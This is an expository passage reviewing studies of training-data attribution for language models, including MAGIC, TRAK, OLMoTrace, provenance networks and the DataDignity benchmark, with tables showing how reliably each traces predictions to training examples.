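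Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a common source of error in methods of this type that use less computation. The methods assumed a simple training algorithm, while most developers use a more complicated one, AdamW. Correcting this mismatch improved the estimates in every setting tested. Accuracy still fell when training steps were larger or when more steps followed the removed example.

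*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The table shows how well the estimates ranked the effects of actual removals, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further.

| Test | Training covered | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom: Gemma-2B, random 1% of examples removed | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
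| Deng and colleagues: Llama 3.2-1B, one example removed from one step | Fine-tuning | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues: 152 million parameters, random groups removed | 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues: 86 million parameters, random groups removed | Whole run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The whole run failed because the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplied it by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth made the scores usable but not accurate. Lee and colleagues checked them against only twelve retrained models for each of two random starts, so the scores may be somewhat better than chance. Even so, good evidence supports these estimates only over short stretches of training, and language models do most of their learning over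 a very long one.

Influence also depends on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random start or the training settings, the new ranking of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). If a state retrained its scoring engine on the same essays, the list of essays that most affected one student's grade could change completely.

Results for whole categories of data were much more stable. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. When they deleted the same amount of random data instead, it solved 148. Deleting all the arithmetic written as computer code had little effect, and the model solved 139. The worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so part of their effect may have come from the format. An auditor who suspects that past hires taught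 the hiring system to favour golfers should likewise retrain it without any of the golf-club entries, instead of looking for the single golfer who influenced it most.

A training record that influences a prediction may itself have been changed during data preparation. In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. An influence method ranked Lillian Asplund's record as the most influential in the prediction for another passenger. Their log of the data preparation, kept in a format based on W3C PROV, showed that her age was missing and that a script had filled in the median. They didn't check whether her record had actually influenced the prediction. If it had, the prediction would have depended partly on the age the script filled in.

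### Do the top-ranked examples contain the fact?

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For the questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highest.

How well a prediction could be traced to training data depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the same pattern. For words such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, found the right sentences every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

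For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", most of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, though they may still have influenced the prediction. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts for which Wikipedia offered enough evidence. The model trained without the sentences that named both parts of a fact still got about 60% of those 660 right. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also pick the right answer because it is a common one or because the model knows related facts, in which case no single document is the source.

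Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by teaching a model invented facts, so they knew every document it could have learned each fact from. The TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had fifty differently worded ones. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. BM25 still did well because each invented fact had distinctive words.

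Part of the trouble was that the methods averaged over every token in a document, although only a few tokens stated the fact. The standard measure of error, −ln p, also gives little weight to a token that the model already predicts with high probability p:

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log-odds)

If the model is 99% sure of the token that states the fact, that token has only a hundredth of the effect on the score that it would have with log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with distractors, the share of correct documents that a simple method found rose from 1% to 100%.

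They also tested the changes on a separate collection of real facts by retraining the model without the highest-ranked documents. Accuracy fell by 30% using the best earlier method's rankings and by 46% using the rankings with both changes. This is better evidence of influence than finding documents that state the fact, because it measures how much accuracy the model loses without the documents.

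### Searching for the words

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built, searches a model's training data for exact matches to the model's output. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passages that also occur in the training data and keeps those made up of the least common words. It then lists up to ten documents for each passage, ranked by how well they match the whole conversation. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same phrase.

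A match proves that the document was in the training data, which most companies don't let outsiders check. It doesn't prove that the document affected the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. If a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, the software picks ten at random, so it may leave out equally good matches.

The search also misses documents where the model learned the same thing in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace performed much worse than a competing tool on code passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

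### Models that decide by example

A nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions can be traced directly to particular training examples. The classifier stores the training examples, finds the few most similar to a new case, and predicts the most common outcome among them. Suppose a lender looks at the three most similar past borrowers, of whom two repaid and one defaulted, and approves the application. Those three borrowers' records determined the decision. The retraining test also takes almost no computation, because training consists only of storing the records. If the lender deletes the record of one of the two who repaid, the fourth most similar borrower takes her place. If that borrower defaulted, the lender refuses the application.

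The neighbours' votes are a complete trace if a person chose the measure of similarity, such as the difference in income. For essays or photographs, a neural network usually has to measure the similarity, and its weights depend on all the examples it learned from. It may then be impossible to trace why the system chose those neighbours, even though their votes remain traceable.

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) train a neural network to match each input to a training example as part of its normal operation. In their simplest design, the network has one output for every training image and learns to match each training image to its own output. A new image gets the class of the training image it is matched to. To help the network generalise, they sometimes train it to match an image to a different one of the same class. A second design has two branches, one that predicts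 the class and another that matches the input to a training image.

These were the results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

| Design | Right digit | Right training image named |
|---|---|---|
| One branch, always trained on the image's own number | 84.6% | 100% |
| One branch, trained on another image of the same digit half the time | 98.8% | 49.6% |
| Two branches | 99.1% | 98.2% |

The two-branch network correctly classified 83.2% of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, compared with 30.3% for the one-branch network that only memorised.

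Kayyam and colleagues measured the last column on the training images themselves, so it shows only that the network recognises a picture it has already seen. A new picture has no correct training image for the network to identify.

Whether the named image caused the prediction depends on the network's design. With one branch, the image's label is the prediction, so changing that label would change the result, though the other training images also helped determine which image the network named. With two branches, the other branch predicts the class, so switching off the naming branch after training would not change any prediction. Kayyam and colleagues describe the version in the table as predicting the class first and then searching only the training images of that class. If it misclassifies a 4 as a 9, it will name a 9 that resembles the picture, which will make the mistake look well supported.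 To learn whether the named image affected the prediction, someone would still have to retrain the network without it.

The designs are also hard to scale, because every training example needs its own output. Kayyam and colleagues suggest including outputs for only a selection of representative examples. If the class branch still learned from all the data, an example outside the selection could affect a decision but would have no output to identify it.

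### Invented articles and decoys

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well similarity can identify the source of an answer when the true source is known. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and trained nine open models further on these articles. They then asked each model questions about the articles and tried to find the source of each answer.

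The collection also contained decoys with the same topic, names and style as an article but without the facts needed for the answer, or with those facts altered. Li and colleagues compared eleven ways of searching by text similarity with a ranking model of their own, which they had trained on other articles to tell real sources from decoys. The table shows how often a correct source was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models:

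| How they asked the question | Best text search | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Within a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| **Average** | **37.3%** | **52.2%** |

The text-search figures are best-case results, because Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven methods separately for each model and type of question. Even so, ranking by similarity put no correct source in the top ten for almost half of the plain questions and nearly all of the indirect ones. BM25 did much better on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, where distinctive words linked each question to its sources.

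Li and colleagues write that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof that a document caused the answer. Their benchmark can't always identify the cause either. It counts any rewording of an article as correct, so it doesn't show which version the model learned the fact from. The decoys also seem to have been in the models' training data. If a model learned an altered fact from a decoy and repeated it, the decoy would be the true source, but the benchmark would count the decoy as incorrect.
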